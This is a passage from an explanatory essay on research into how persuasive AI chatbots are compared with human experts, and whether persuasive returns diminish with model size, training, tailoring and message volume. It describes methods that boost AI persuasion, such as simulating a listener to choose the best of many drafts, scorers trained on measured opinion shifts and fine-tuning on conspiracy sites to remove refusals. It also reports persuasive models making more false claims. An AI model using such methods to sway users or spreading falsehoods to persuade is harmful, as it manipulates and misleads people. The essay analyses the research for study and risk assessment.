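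That conclusion is too strong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that prompting and post-training (further training after a model has learned from its main body of text) increased persuasiveness more than making the model bigger or tailoring its messages to the individual. But the paper's main results concern opinions straight after a conversation, not lasting changes. It also mentions influential theories of communication that say there are hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. If those theories are right, more data would bring an AI closer to those limits without raising them.

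People also learn, and *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a friend's objection that humans, unlike software, adapt to new exploits. A line that has worked on a million people is likely to become notorious, as emails from foreign princes did. An AI would then have to find a new line, although it would also have a million conversations in which to look for one.

### Testing messages on a simulated listener

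An AI that could simulate you accurately could try a thousand messages on the simulation and send you only the best, without having to practise on you. A commenter on the same essay makes this argument and adds that a persuader could also work out which arguments suit which types of people. Burtell and Woodside compare choosing among many replies to having a team of speechwriters and using the speech that seems likely to be received best. The AI could also plan several replies ahead, as a chess program plans moves, and plan again from your actual answer each time.

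The formula for the best of N people also works for messages. If the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand is a little over three standard deviations better than the average draft. The AI gets that full gain only if the simulation ranks the drafts perfectly. Otherwise, the expected gain is multiplied by the correlation between the simulated and real effects. With a correlation of 0.3, choosing from a thousand drafts gains about one standard deviation, and choosing from a million gains about one and a half. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 would gain nearly two with only a thousand drafts, so better simulations would help much more than extra drafts.

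It is unclear how accurate such a simulation could be. Many people have written a lot online, which shows how they talk but not necessarily how they would respond to a stranger who wants something from them. Their response may also depend on how they slept or whom they have just argued with, and the simulation would lack that information. Even a good simulation would help little if the drafts were all about equally persuasive. If the drafts' persuasive effects had a standard deviation of half a point on the 0 to 100 scale, an AI with the weaker simulation would gain half a point by choosing the best of a thousand.

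## Whether AI has passed the best human persuaders

In text chats with strangers, AI has now out-persuaded every group of people that Hackenburg and colleagues tested against it, including world championship debaters. Whether this means AI has passed the best human persuaders depends on how good those people were and whether they could use their skills when typing to a stranger. The result is also recent, and in 2025 the evidence as a whole still suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive.

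### The record up to 2025

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran one of the best-known early experiments, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In 600 short debates, 900 people argued assigned sides of questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

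With that information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked it. An 81% increase turns even odds of 1 to 1 into 1.81 to 1, a chance of 1.81 ÷ 2.81, or 64%. This is the source of the widely quoted finding that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time, leaving out the cases where the two were equally persuasive. Without the information, GPT-4's lead was small enough to be due to chance. Having the information did not detectably help human debaters.

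The result is weaker than it sounds. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later withdrew the claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it, because of a calculation error. In every condition except the one where GPT-4 had that information, people tended to end up further from their opponent's view than they began, after spending ten minutes arguing against it. GPT-4 therefore outperformed human debaters who, on average, did not persuade their opponents.

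Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, with people who were paid to persuade. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either Claude or a person, chatted with them about each question, arguing sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing, which gave them a reason to try harder.

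| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. So human persuaders led people to miss about one in nine of the questions they would have got right alone, and Claude led them to miss about one in five.

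Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in how often people followed its advice, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question. Quiz takers who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice 60% of the time afterwards, instead of 73%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than the humans at misleading people but had no clear lead overall.

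*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined twelve results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, a negligible difference, and the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.05 in humans' favour to 0.09 in AI's. But results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so either AI or humans may have had an advantage in some settings.

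The average is also out of date. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of their twelve results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven of the twelve, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. Most of the human persuaders were not experts.

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) pitted twenty experienced human debaters against Llama 3.1, an older model. Independent raters judged 100 debates. The model won 51%, but five of the humans ranked above it in the overall scores. Raters can pick a winner without being persuaded, although their own opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked.

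### Chatbots against campaign adverts

Researchers at Yale used a different benchmark, the adverts that political campaigns run. In an experiment with 5,198 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no detectable difference in persuasive effect between chatting with an AI about immigration policy and watching a video in which a teacher explained their own support for it. There was still no detectable difference five weeks later.

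Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, chatbots from four companies raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points. A 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. These figures are changes in the share of people in favour, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

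This was the only direct comparison with a human in either experiment. The first experiment also covered the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the human video advert with a blank page. Chen and colleagues therefore used the human result from their earlier work, adjusted for differences between the participants. By that estimate, the advert moved 6% of people against a higher minimum wage and the chatbots moved 14%. The second experiment, with newer models, had no human condition.

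Comparing chatbots with adverts is a poor test of persuasive skill, because the chatbots wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation and could answer objections, while a one-minute advert has room for perhaps 150 words and can't answer anything. The comparison might still help a campaign choose between the two, if it could get voters to talk to a chatbot.

### Finding better human opponents

Hackenburg and colleagues published their study in June 2026 and revised it in November. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policy issues, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

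| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | Recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Came through four rounds of an online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | World championship competitors | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | From a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 5.9 |

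The experts had good reason to try and chances to prepare. Across the groups, they could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise on real listeners and win £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead. The debaters each had about five practice conversations.

However, at this stage nobody told any of them how persuasive they had been. The tournament contestants learned only whether they had reached the next round. A debater could have finished five practice conversations with the wrong idea of what worked.

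The canvassers moved listeners about seven points, while the tournament winners, who were members of the public, managed about eight. The two groups took part in different experiments, so the comparison is rough. The canvassers' lower result is less surprising given that the tournament had selected people for being persuasive in exactly this kind of text chat, while a canvasser on a doorstep can use their voice and watch the other person's face.

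The human persuaders may have used the wrong approach. The researchers had instructed the AI to rely on information, while the humans said that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, the listener's values or sympathetic questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which people relied on facts, and the AI outperformed them by six points too.

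### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, 43 elite debaters used a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. They improved by about a point, if at all, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The researchers also ran a version of the AI that they held to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

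| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human pace | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | n/a |

It was easy to delay the AI's messages, but harder to control their length. When the researchers asked for about 51 words, some models wrote too much and others too little. So each day they set a new target:

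new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. The AI therefore matched the debaters' length on average, although individual messages could be longer or shorter.

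The AI lost its lead when it worked at a human pace, so its advantage seems to come from how fast it produces content.

### What the extra words were doing

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words mattered because they contained more facts, or at least more claims that sounded factual. Using software, they counted about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the slowed AI.

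This count, which they call claim density, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI conversations. Once the researchers adjusted for it, the remaining difference between AI and humans was about a point and could have been due to chance. Claim density also predicted persuasion better than word count did.

Listeners' ratings of their partners fit this account. Slowing the AI down took about 12 points off their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned, but only six or seven off their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat.

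The claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, and listeners who had heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. This is some evidence against Hugo Mercier's view that people are good at rejecting bad information. But these listeners risked nothing by believing a false statistic about UK policy, and people may check more carefully when a mistake could hurt them.

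There are also reasons to doubt that the number of claims persuaded people. Averages for 13 groups usually fit a trend more closely than individual conversations would. Slowing the AI changed its message length, delays and number of claims all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Even if claims do matter, they could work in several ways. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener, or people might just be impressed that someone has so much to say.

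The Yale experiments are harder to reconcile with this account. Chen and colleagues told the chatbots to persuade with information, using an instruction from earlier work by Hackenburg's group. Overall, the instruction didn't help. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Heavier use of sources and numbers had almost no relation to how far people's opinions moved. Urging people to do something, such as calling their state representative, had the strongest relation, although a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a call to someone it has already persuaded.

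A third explanation, from Liu and colleagues, is that Claude wrote more than the humans did, about 70 words on each quiz question compared with 14. This difference may account for much of Claude's lead, but the estimate was very uncertain. There was firmer evidence that Claude gained a smaller part of its lead by using words like "completely" and "definitely" more often. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI used fewer such words than the humans and still won. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where the listener mainly wants to know whether the speaker has the right answer.

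The evidence that AI's lead came from throughput is good, but what the extra text contributed is less clear. It is therefore risky to guess how persuasive an AI would be if it made several hundred claims instead of 37.

### Raising money

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, and earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. So in their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked AI and 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for that charity. After the conversation, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

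Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. Listeners also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, so it didn't raise more by giving them so many facts that the conversation became unpleasant.

The researchers helped the AI by telling it to explain what an individual donation achieves, which an earlier study had found effective at getting people to act. They also chose Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had consistently done best in the previous experiments. The canvassers had experience, but most of it probably came from asking for much larger sums in person. Between 2016 and 2023, AppcoUK raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each.

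This difference in behaviour is real, but someone who will part with 21 pence of a pound they were just promised won't necessarily part with £36 of their own money, let alone their savings.

### What remained after several months

The researchers contacted their listeners again in September 2026. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their attitudes a second time, five to ten months after their conversations.

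| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

AI was still ahead by 1.5 points but had lost about 85% of its effect. When listeners received another £1 after about four and a half months, the researchers couldn't detect any effect of the earlier conversation on donations, whether the conversation had been with an AI or a canvasser.

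At the follow-up, AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had kept of theirs. This helps rule out the possibility that AI's lead came from long, instant messages that may have overwhelmed people before they could think of objections. Psychologists have found that opinions people change without much thought tend not to last, so in that case AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' did.

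All these figures are for a single conversation of about 15 minutes. The researchers haven't yet tested whether repeating it weekly would make the effect last.

### Reading the human plateau

The human persuaders' results varied little within each group, with an estimated standard deviation between individuals of only about 0.7 points. None of the 318 individual estimates exceeded AI's average of 13.9. Since AI moved similar listeners further, something other than the listeners limited the humans.

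Skill still made a difference between the groups. By these estimates, elite debaters moved listeners about nine points and ordinary people less than six. So persuaders can improve, at least up to the debaters' level, even though the best debaters hardly stood out from the other debaters.

The AI's lead of 4.6 points over the elite debaters is about six and a half times the estimated standard deviation of 0.7. If the debaters' abilities followed Scott Alexander's bell curve, even the best of eight billion people of their general standard would probably only just match the AI. But this result depends heavily on the estimated standard deviation. Each debater held so few conversations that we can't rule out a true figure of 1.4 points, in which case about one such debater in 2,000 would match the AI.

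The tie at human pace suggests that the amount of text might limit how far a persuader can move someone. Perhaps 300 words, exchanged over a quarter of an hour, can move a stranger only about ten points, whoever writes them. If so, the elite debaters were already near the limit for the amount they could type, and the AI passed them only by typing more. Greater intelligence would then add little to a short message, but it could still help a persuader who had room for a long one.

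This is an inference from the tie, which could also mean that the AI and the debaters had different strengths that happened to balance. The AI probably knew more facts, for example, while a debater may have been better at choosing the one that mattered. A persuader with both strengths would then beat them both without writing more.

The slowed AI may also have been some way below its best. The researchers gave it the same strategy as before, supplying a lot of information, which may suit 300-word messages much better than 50-word ones. A model trained to persuade in 50 words might do better. An earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues provides slight evidence for this. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it wrote less than its human opponents and was at least as persuasive. However, those opponents were ordinary people, who may have been far from making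 the best use of their words.

Waiting a minute and a half for each reply may also have bored or distracted people, which would weaken any persuader's effect however good the replies were. And the samples, 1,396 conversations for the slowed AI and 1,081 for the coached debaters, were too small to rule out a difference of about a point in either direction.

To distinguish between some of these readings, researchers could keep the messages short but remove the delay, then train or prompt different models to be as persuasive as possible in 50 words. If every model still stopped at about ten points, a limit per unit of text would become much more believable. If one of them reached fourteen, we would know that the debaters had fallen well short of how persuasive 50 words can be.

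Part of the human disadvantage also came from the rules. To keep AI-written text out, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker can paste in an answer prepared weeks earlier, with statistics. The debaters might have closed some of the gap with good prepared answers, without becoming more skilful.

### The persuaders nobody tested

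In a more recent essay, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) separates professionals from the best people in a field. The essay again gives Bill Clinton and Zhou Enlai as examples of the highest human level, and adds Donald Trump on television. By that standard, the 19 canvassers were experienced professionals but not the best in their field. The debaters were among the best in the world at competitive debating, where the aim is to impress judges who know the rules. Changing a stranger's mind about a policy is a related but slightly different skill.

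Hackenburg and colleagues name experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians as groups that might do better. A good car salesman usually succeeds by finding out what the customer is worried about, rather than by making 37 claims about the car. He can also offer a discount or suggest a test drive. Little of that would help him argue for a policy in a chat window.

The listeners were also limited to people who had signed up for paid surveys and agreed to a conversation. AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so it doesn't seem to depend on one type of person. But people who would never agree to such a chat might respond differently, and we can't infer from the results how many voters would agree to one during an election.

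All the persuaders were also strangers to their listeners. Much real persuasion by text happens between people who know each other, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that messages from friends can be unusually effective. If your sister, who is a nurse, texts you to get a lump checked, she doesn't need 300 words to persuade you, because you have trusted her for years. Neither the AI nor the debaters had that trust.

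The experiments also didn't include face-to-face conversation. Putting political messages on video seems to make them only slightly more persuasive, but someone standing in front of you can see you hesitate, and you may find it embarrassing to refuse them. Speech would also take away the AI's five-to-one advantage in words, unless the AI spoke much faster than people can comfortably follow. A person speaking at an ordinary pace gets through 300 words in about two minutes, so a debater in a room could say in a quarter of an hour what would take over an hour and a half to type at the speed of these chats.

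## Whether returns to persuasive effort diminish

AI beat the human experts largely by writing more, so it might do even better by writing more still. A persuader can also increase other inputs, such as contacts with voters, model size, training or knowledge of the listener. Returns diminish when each extra unit of an input adds less than the one before. This can happen with one input while more of another would still help a lot.

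### More campaigning

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, run with a union-backed organisation. In each experiment, a real campaign contacted some voters and left a comparable group alone. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election.

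That zero is the effect of one more contact. By the time a canvasser knocks, an American voter has usually had months of adverts and news and knows each candidate's party. The first few things people hear about an unknown candidate may matter a lot, while the two-hundredth may not matter at all. Broockman and Kalla later found that information was more persuasive when it concerned candidates people knew less about, which fits this reading. So the zero doesn't mean that whole campaigns achieve nothing. A candidate who stopped campaigning while the opponent carried on might lose badly.

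A few messages could also be very persuasive even if the average effect is near zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for such messages by testing 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The average effect was small regardless of who made the advert, who watched it, or whether it attacked or promoted a candidate.

In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) compared 617 adverts that 51 campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. They found that the adverts differed only slightly in how persuasive they were, but by enough that picking a better one could decide a close election. Common theories about what makes an advert persuasive did little to predict which ones would work, so campaigns had to test their adverts to find out.

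Testing has diminishing returns too. Suppose the average advert moves people two points, and the adverts' true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five adverts would move people about 3.2 points, the best of 50 about 4.2 and the best of 500 about 5.0. Each tenfold increase in adverts adds about a point or less, even if the tests always identify the best one.

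Real tests measure the differences between adverts imprecisely. The tests in the archive had only about 800 people per advert, including control groups. If a campaign shows two adverts to 800 people each and asks a yes-or-no question that divides them evenly, the difference between the two groups' answers has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Asking people's opinions beforehand narrows the margin, but small differences remain hard to detect.

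### Bigger models

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models. The smallest had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest probably had more than 300 billion. The models wrote 720 messages of 150 to 250 words on American policy issues. Most of the 25,982 participants read one message before giving their opinion, while a control group read nothing.

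A model of average size moved readers 5.8 points. Larger models did better, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(new size ÷ old size).

Only the ratio of the two sizes matters in this formula. Doubling a model's size adds 1.26 × 0.69, or about 0.9 points, whatever its starting size. A tenfold increase adds 2.9 points.

| Old size | New size | Extra parameters | Gain |
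|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30 billion | 27 billion | 2.9 points |
| 30 billion | 300 billion | 270 billion | 2.9 points |
| 300 billion | 3 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 2.9 points |

Each tenfold increase in parameters produces the same gain in persuasion. Returns therefore diminish steeply, but a logarithmic curve never becomes flat, so with enough parameters it would eventually reach the end of the rating scale.

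An S-shaped curve, which levels off, fitted the data slightly better than the logarithmic curve. It predicts that increasing model size from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters would add less than one point, and that increasing it from 300 billion to 30 trillion would add 1.25. The logarithmic curve predicts gains of 2.9 and 5.8. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the predictions go well beyond the sizes they assumed for their largest models, so the data are weak evidence of a ceiling.

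The researchers also examined why larger models were more persuasive. The smallest models often wrote incoherent text, wandered off topic or failed to argue for the assigned side. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the link between size and persuasiveness shrank and could have been due to chance. The largest models already had perfect scores for coherence and staying on topic, so they could not become more persuasive by improving on either.

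*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, described an "imminent ceiling" of about 12 points on what single messages could gain from bigger models. It added that the ceiling might be higher for models trained to persuade.

### Training, prompting and conversation

The same group then studied other inputs in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. The paper reports three experiments in the UK with 19 models and 707 political issues. Some people took part more than once, so the 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

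| Change | Starting effect | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in a model's main training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the computing power | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of an older one | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| A trained scorer to choose the best reply, with open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same kind of scorer, with commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
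| Tailoring the argument to the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 6.1 to 6.9 | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, but OpenAI had trained them differently after their main training. The newer version gained more persuasiveness than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power, though they couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

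The researchers built the scorer themselves. They collected 56,283 conversations between GPT-4o and real people and trained a model on them to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. The persuading AI then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This raised the effect of a small, 8-billion-parameter model from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing to their persuasiveness.

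The scorer may have helped commercial models less because they were already more persuasive, which left less room to persuade listeners further. The researchers suggest instead that these models' drafts were too similar for choosing between them to make much difference, in which case more varied drafts would restore some of the gain.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found by contrast that gains shrank in the last stage of training, when 835 people read texts on ten political issues. The team first trained a small model on conspiracy websites to overcome its refusals to write persuasively. Further training on persuasive arguments raised its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations. The last stage, which taught the model to favour the stronger of two arguments, added only 0.03.

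Persuasiveness appears to have stopped improving after one step of training, but the experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect further gains. Texts by GPT-4 persuaded people no more than a neutral text did, which conflicts with most other research. Some of the gain from the middle stage may also have come from repairing damage that the conspiracy material had done to the model's arguments.

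*The Levers of Political Persuasion* also estimates the effect of using every lever at once. The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, prompt, training and tailoring, then measured how far those listeners had moved. They had moved 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Those who had disagreed at the start had moved 26.1 points. The overall figure is lower partly because many listeners already agreed and had less room to move.

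### Knowing more about the listener

Tailoring messages to the listener made AI only slightly more persuasive in the *Levers* experiments, although many people had expected it to be AI's great strength. The models could receive a listener's opinion, their reasons for holding it and nine other details, such as age, party and political knowledge. Three ways of using this information increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and none increased it by more than one point.

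Earlier experiments found no clear gain from tailoring messages to individual readers. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), tailored messages written by GPT-4 were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) got a similar result. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages over generic ones, whereas the much larger *Levers* experiments put the advantage of conversation at about three points. The gain from tailoring is probably real too, but much smaller.

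Tailoring can help only if different arguments work on different people, so the small gain is some evidence against the idea that an AI could become far more persuasive by finding the right approach for each person. But nine details and a short explanation are much less than a close friend knows. These experiments were also about politics, and people may differ more in what would make them trust a stranger or leave a job.

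Listeners seem to differ in how far they move. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. They sorted 84 of these conversations into two groups. In 44 of them, people stayed close to their starting belief, moving about four points on average. In the other 40, people moved about 44 points, mostly in the first few messages, and then drifted partway back.

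If that pattern is typical, returns to extra messages diminish quickly within a conversation, both for people who resist and for people who give way. But the contrast between the groups is probably exaggerated. The sorting method would have divided people into a high and a low group even if they had varied smoothly. GPT-5 also argued against whichever side a person started on, so anyone whose first rating was unusually high or low by chance would tend to move toward GPT-5's side even without being persuaded.

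### The loss of accuracy

Persuasion gains in the *Levers* experiments often came with more false claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, its claims were about 13 points less accurate than the older version's. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%.

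The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the gains. One model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models may run out of good material, since only so many well-established facts support any given policy. A model that needs 25 of them in nine minutes may start to use doubtful ones. If so, an honest persuader would reach diminishing returns sooner than a dishonest one, unless listeners could tell sound claims from doubtful ones.

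### Opinions and actions

More persuasive effort may still get more people to act even after it has stopped changing more opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

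The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. In the second experiment, telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine several techniques.

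One reason may be that the AI changed opinions and gained signatures among different people. Opinions moved mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons may just need to be asked to sign, and to do it now, rather than be given 20 facts about the weapons.

These correlations are too imprecise to show that the two effects are unrelated. With only eight strategies, a true correlation of 0.7 could easily have produced an estimate of 0.18. All eight strategies also worked fairly well on signatures, so their ranking could have been largely due to chance. But a researcher who measured only opinions would have had good reason to recommend the facts, which would have been the wrong choice for getting petitions signed.

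### Extrapolating from the number of claims

In the 2026 contest between AI and human experts, the unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and moved listeners 4.2 points further than the slowed AI, which made about 12. Going from 12 to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling in the number of claims went with about 2.6 points of additional movement.

If that rate continued and the claims themselves caused the gain, another ten points would take 10 ÷ 2.6, or about 3.8, further doublings. That is about 14 times as many claims, or roughly 530. The AI used around 50 words per claim, so 530 claims would run to more than 26,000 words and take over two hours to read at 200 words a minute. Few people would finish, so an AI that had only this method would soon reach a channel limit.

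But either assumption could be wrong, because the contest had no conversations with hundreds of claims, and very different curves can pass through the same two points. The table compares the logarithmic curve with one that levels off at 17.5 points, given by 17.5 × n ÷ (n + 9.7), where n is the number of claims.

| Claims | Effect if each doubling adds 2.6 points | Effect if the curve levels off |
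|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 37 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 74 | 16.5 | 15.5 |
| 148 | 19.1 | 16.4 |
| 530 | 23.9 | 17.2 |

On the second curve, those 26,000 words gain 3.3 points instead of ten, and no number of claims would gain ten. At 74 claims the two curves differ by only a point, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss.

It is also doubtful that the claims caused the whole gain, because slowing the AI also changed the length and timing of its messages. The debaters' results are another reason for doubt. After coaching, they made 54% more claims per conversation, an increase Hackenburg and colleagues put at 1.6 claims, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. At 2.6 points per doubling, this should have gained them 1.6 points. They gained one, but the true change could have been anything from a loss of half a point to a gain of 2.5, so the result is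 consistent with both the predicted gain and no effect.

The tie between the coached debaters and the slowed AI is harder to explain. The debaters made four or five claims, while the AI made 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have won by more than three points.

The best evidence that claims cause persuasion comes from the *Levers* experiments, in which researchers assigned strategies at random. Strategies that produced more claims were usually more persuasive, with each extra claim associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, the 25 extra claims in the contest should have added 7.5 points, but the actual difference was 4.2. This is only weak evidence that returns diminish as claims increase, because the two studies used different models and issues. A strategy also changes more than the number of claims, since an AI told to cite evidence will probably sound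 more expert too.

### Flattening curves and ceilings

In the 2024 paper on model size, increasing size had nearly stopped making messages more persuasive, and 12 points looked like the limit for a single message. Within about a year, the same lead researcher had evidence of larger effects from models that held conversations, followed better instructions and had different training. These results didn't refute the original estimate, which was about single messages. But they showed that the limit reached by increasing one input while holding the others fixed can be a poor guide to what persuaders will achieve once they change the others.

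Diminishing returns can also coexist with steady progress. If a tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, a developer who quadrupled its computing power every year would gain about one point a year, although each point would require four times as much computing power as the one before. Even that may be optimistic, because computing power was not reliably linked to persuasiveness among the commercial models.

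On the other hand, the evidence casts some doubt on the idea that AI persuasiveness will rise sharply as models become more intelligent. No single lever in the *Levers* experiments added more than about four points, and the gains partly overlap. For example, conversation helps partly because it gives an AI room for facts, so the gains from conversation and from facts can't simply be added together. To move the average listener 50 points in one short chat, an AI would probably need a method nobody has tried, rather than more of the existing ones.

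### The shortage of feedback

Persuaders may also stop improving because they can't tell what works. A chess player learns the result of every game, but a canvasser who has a friendly talk about housing policy usually never learns whether the other person's opinion changed, let alone whether the change lasted. Someone can have 10,000 such conversations and repeat the same mistakes in most of them. Their results would level off far below the limit set by their listeners, but to an observer the plateau would look the same as if they had reached that limit.

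AI developers face a similar problem. Models learn mostly from text, which contains plenty of arguments but rarely records whether they changed anyone's mind. In the *Levers* experiments, imitating successful conversations hardly helped, but a scorer trained on measured changes of opinion helped open models a good deal. This suggests that the models had lacked feedback on which arguments work.

Simulated listeners would be a cheap substitute for people if they behaved like them. Moore and colleagues had an AI judge rate how human listeners seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, and an ordinary chatbot playing the part scored about 65. The chatbot was also too easily swayed by a naive persuader, so a model that practised on it might get better at persuading chatbots but not people. A more elaborate simulation, which tracked several linked beliefs and updated them after each message,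 scored 81, but a listener can seem human to an AI judge without responding to arguments as a human would.

Real feedback on opinions is slow to collect but not very expensive. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations behind the scorer come to about 8,400 hours, or four years of full-time listening. At £12 an hour, roughly what listeners earned in the 2026 contest, that would cost about £100,000, which a large AI company could afford many times over. Feedback on lasting change is harder to get, because a developer who wants to know what someone will believe in a year has to wait a year. Fraudsters usually find out much sooner whether they have persuaded someone, because they can see whether the victim pays.

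## What the success rates of con artists and phishers show

Fraud is one of the few kinds of persuasion in which targets give up something valuable and the persuader can count the results. It is also the closest everyday equivalent to Narayanan and Kapoor's test of whether a persuader can get people to act against their own interests. Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many people the fraudster tried as well as how many paid, but stories about famous con artists usually leave out the failures.

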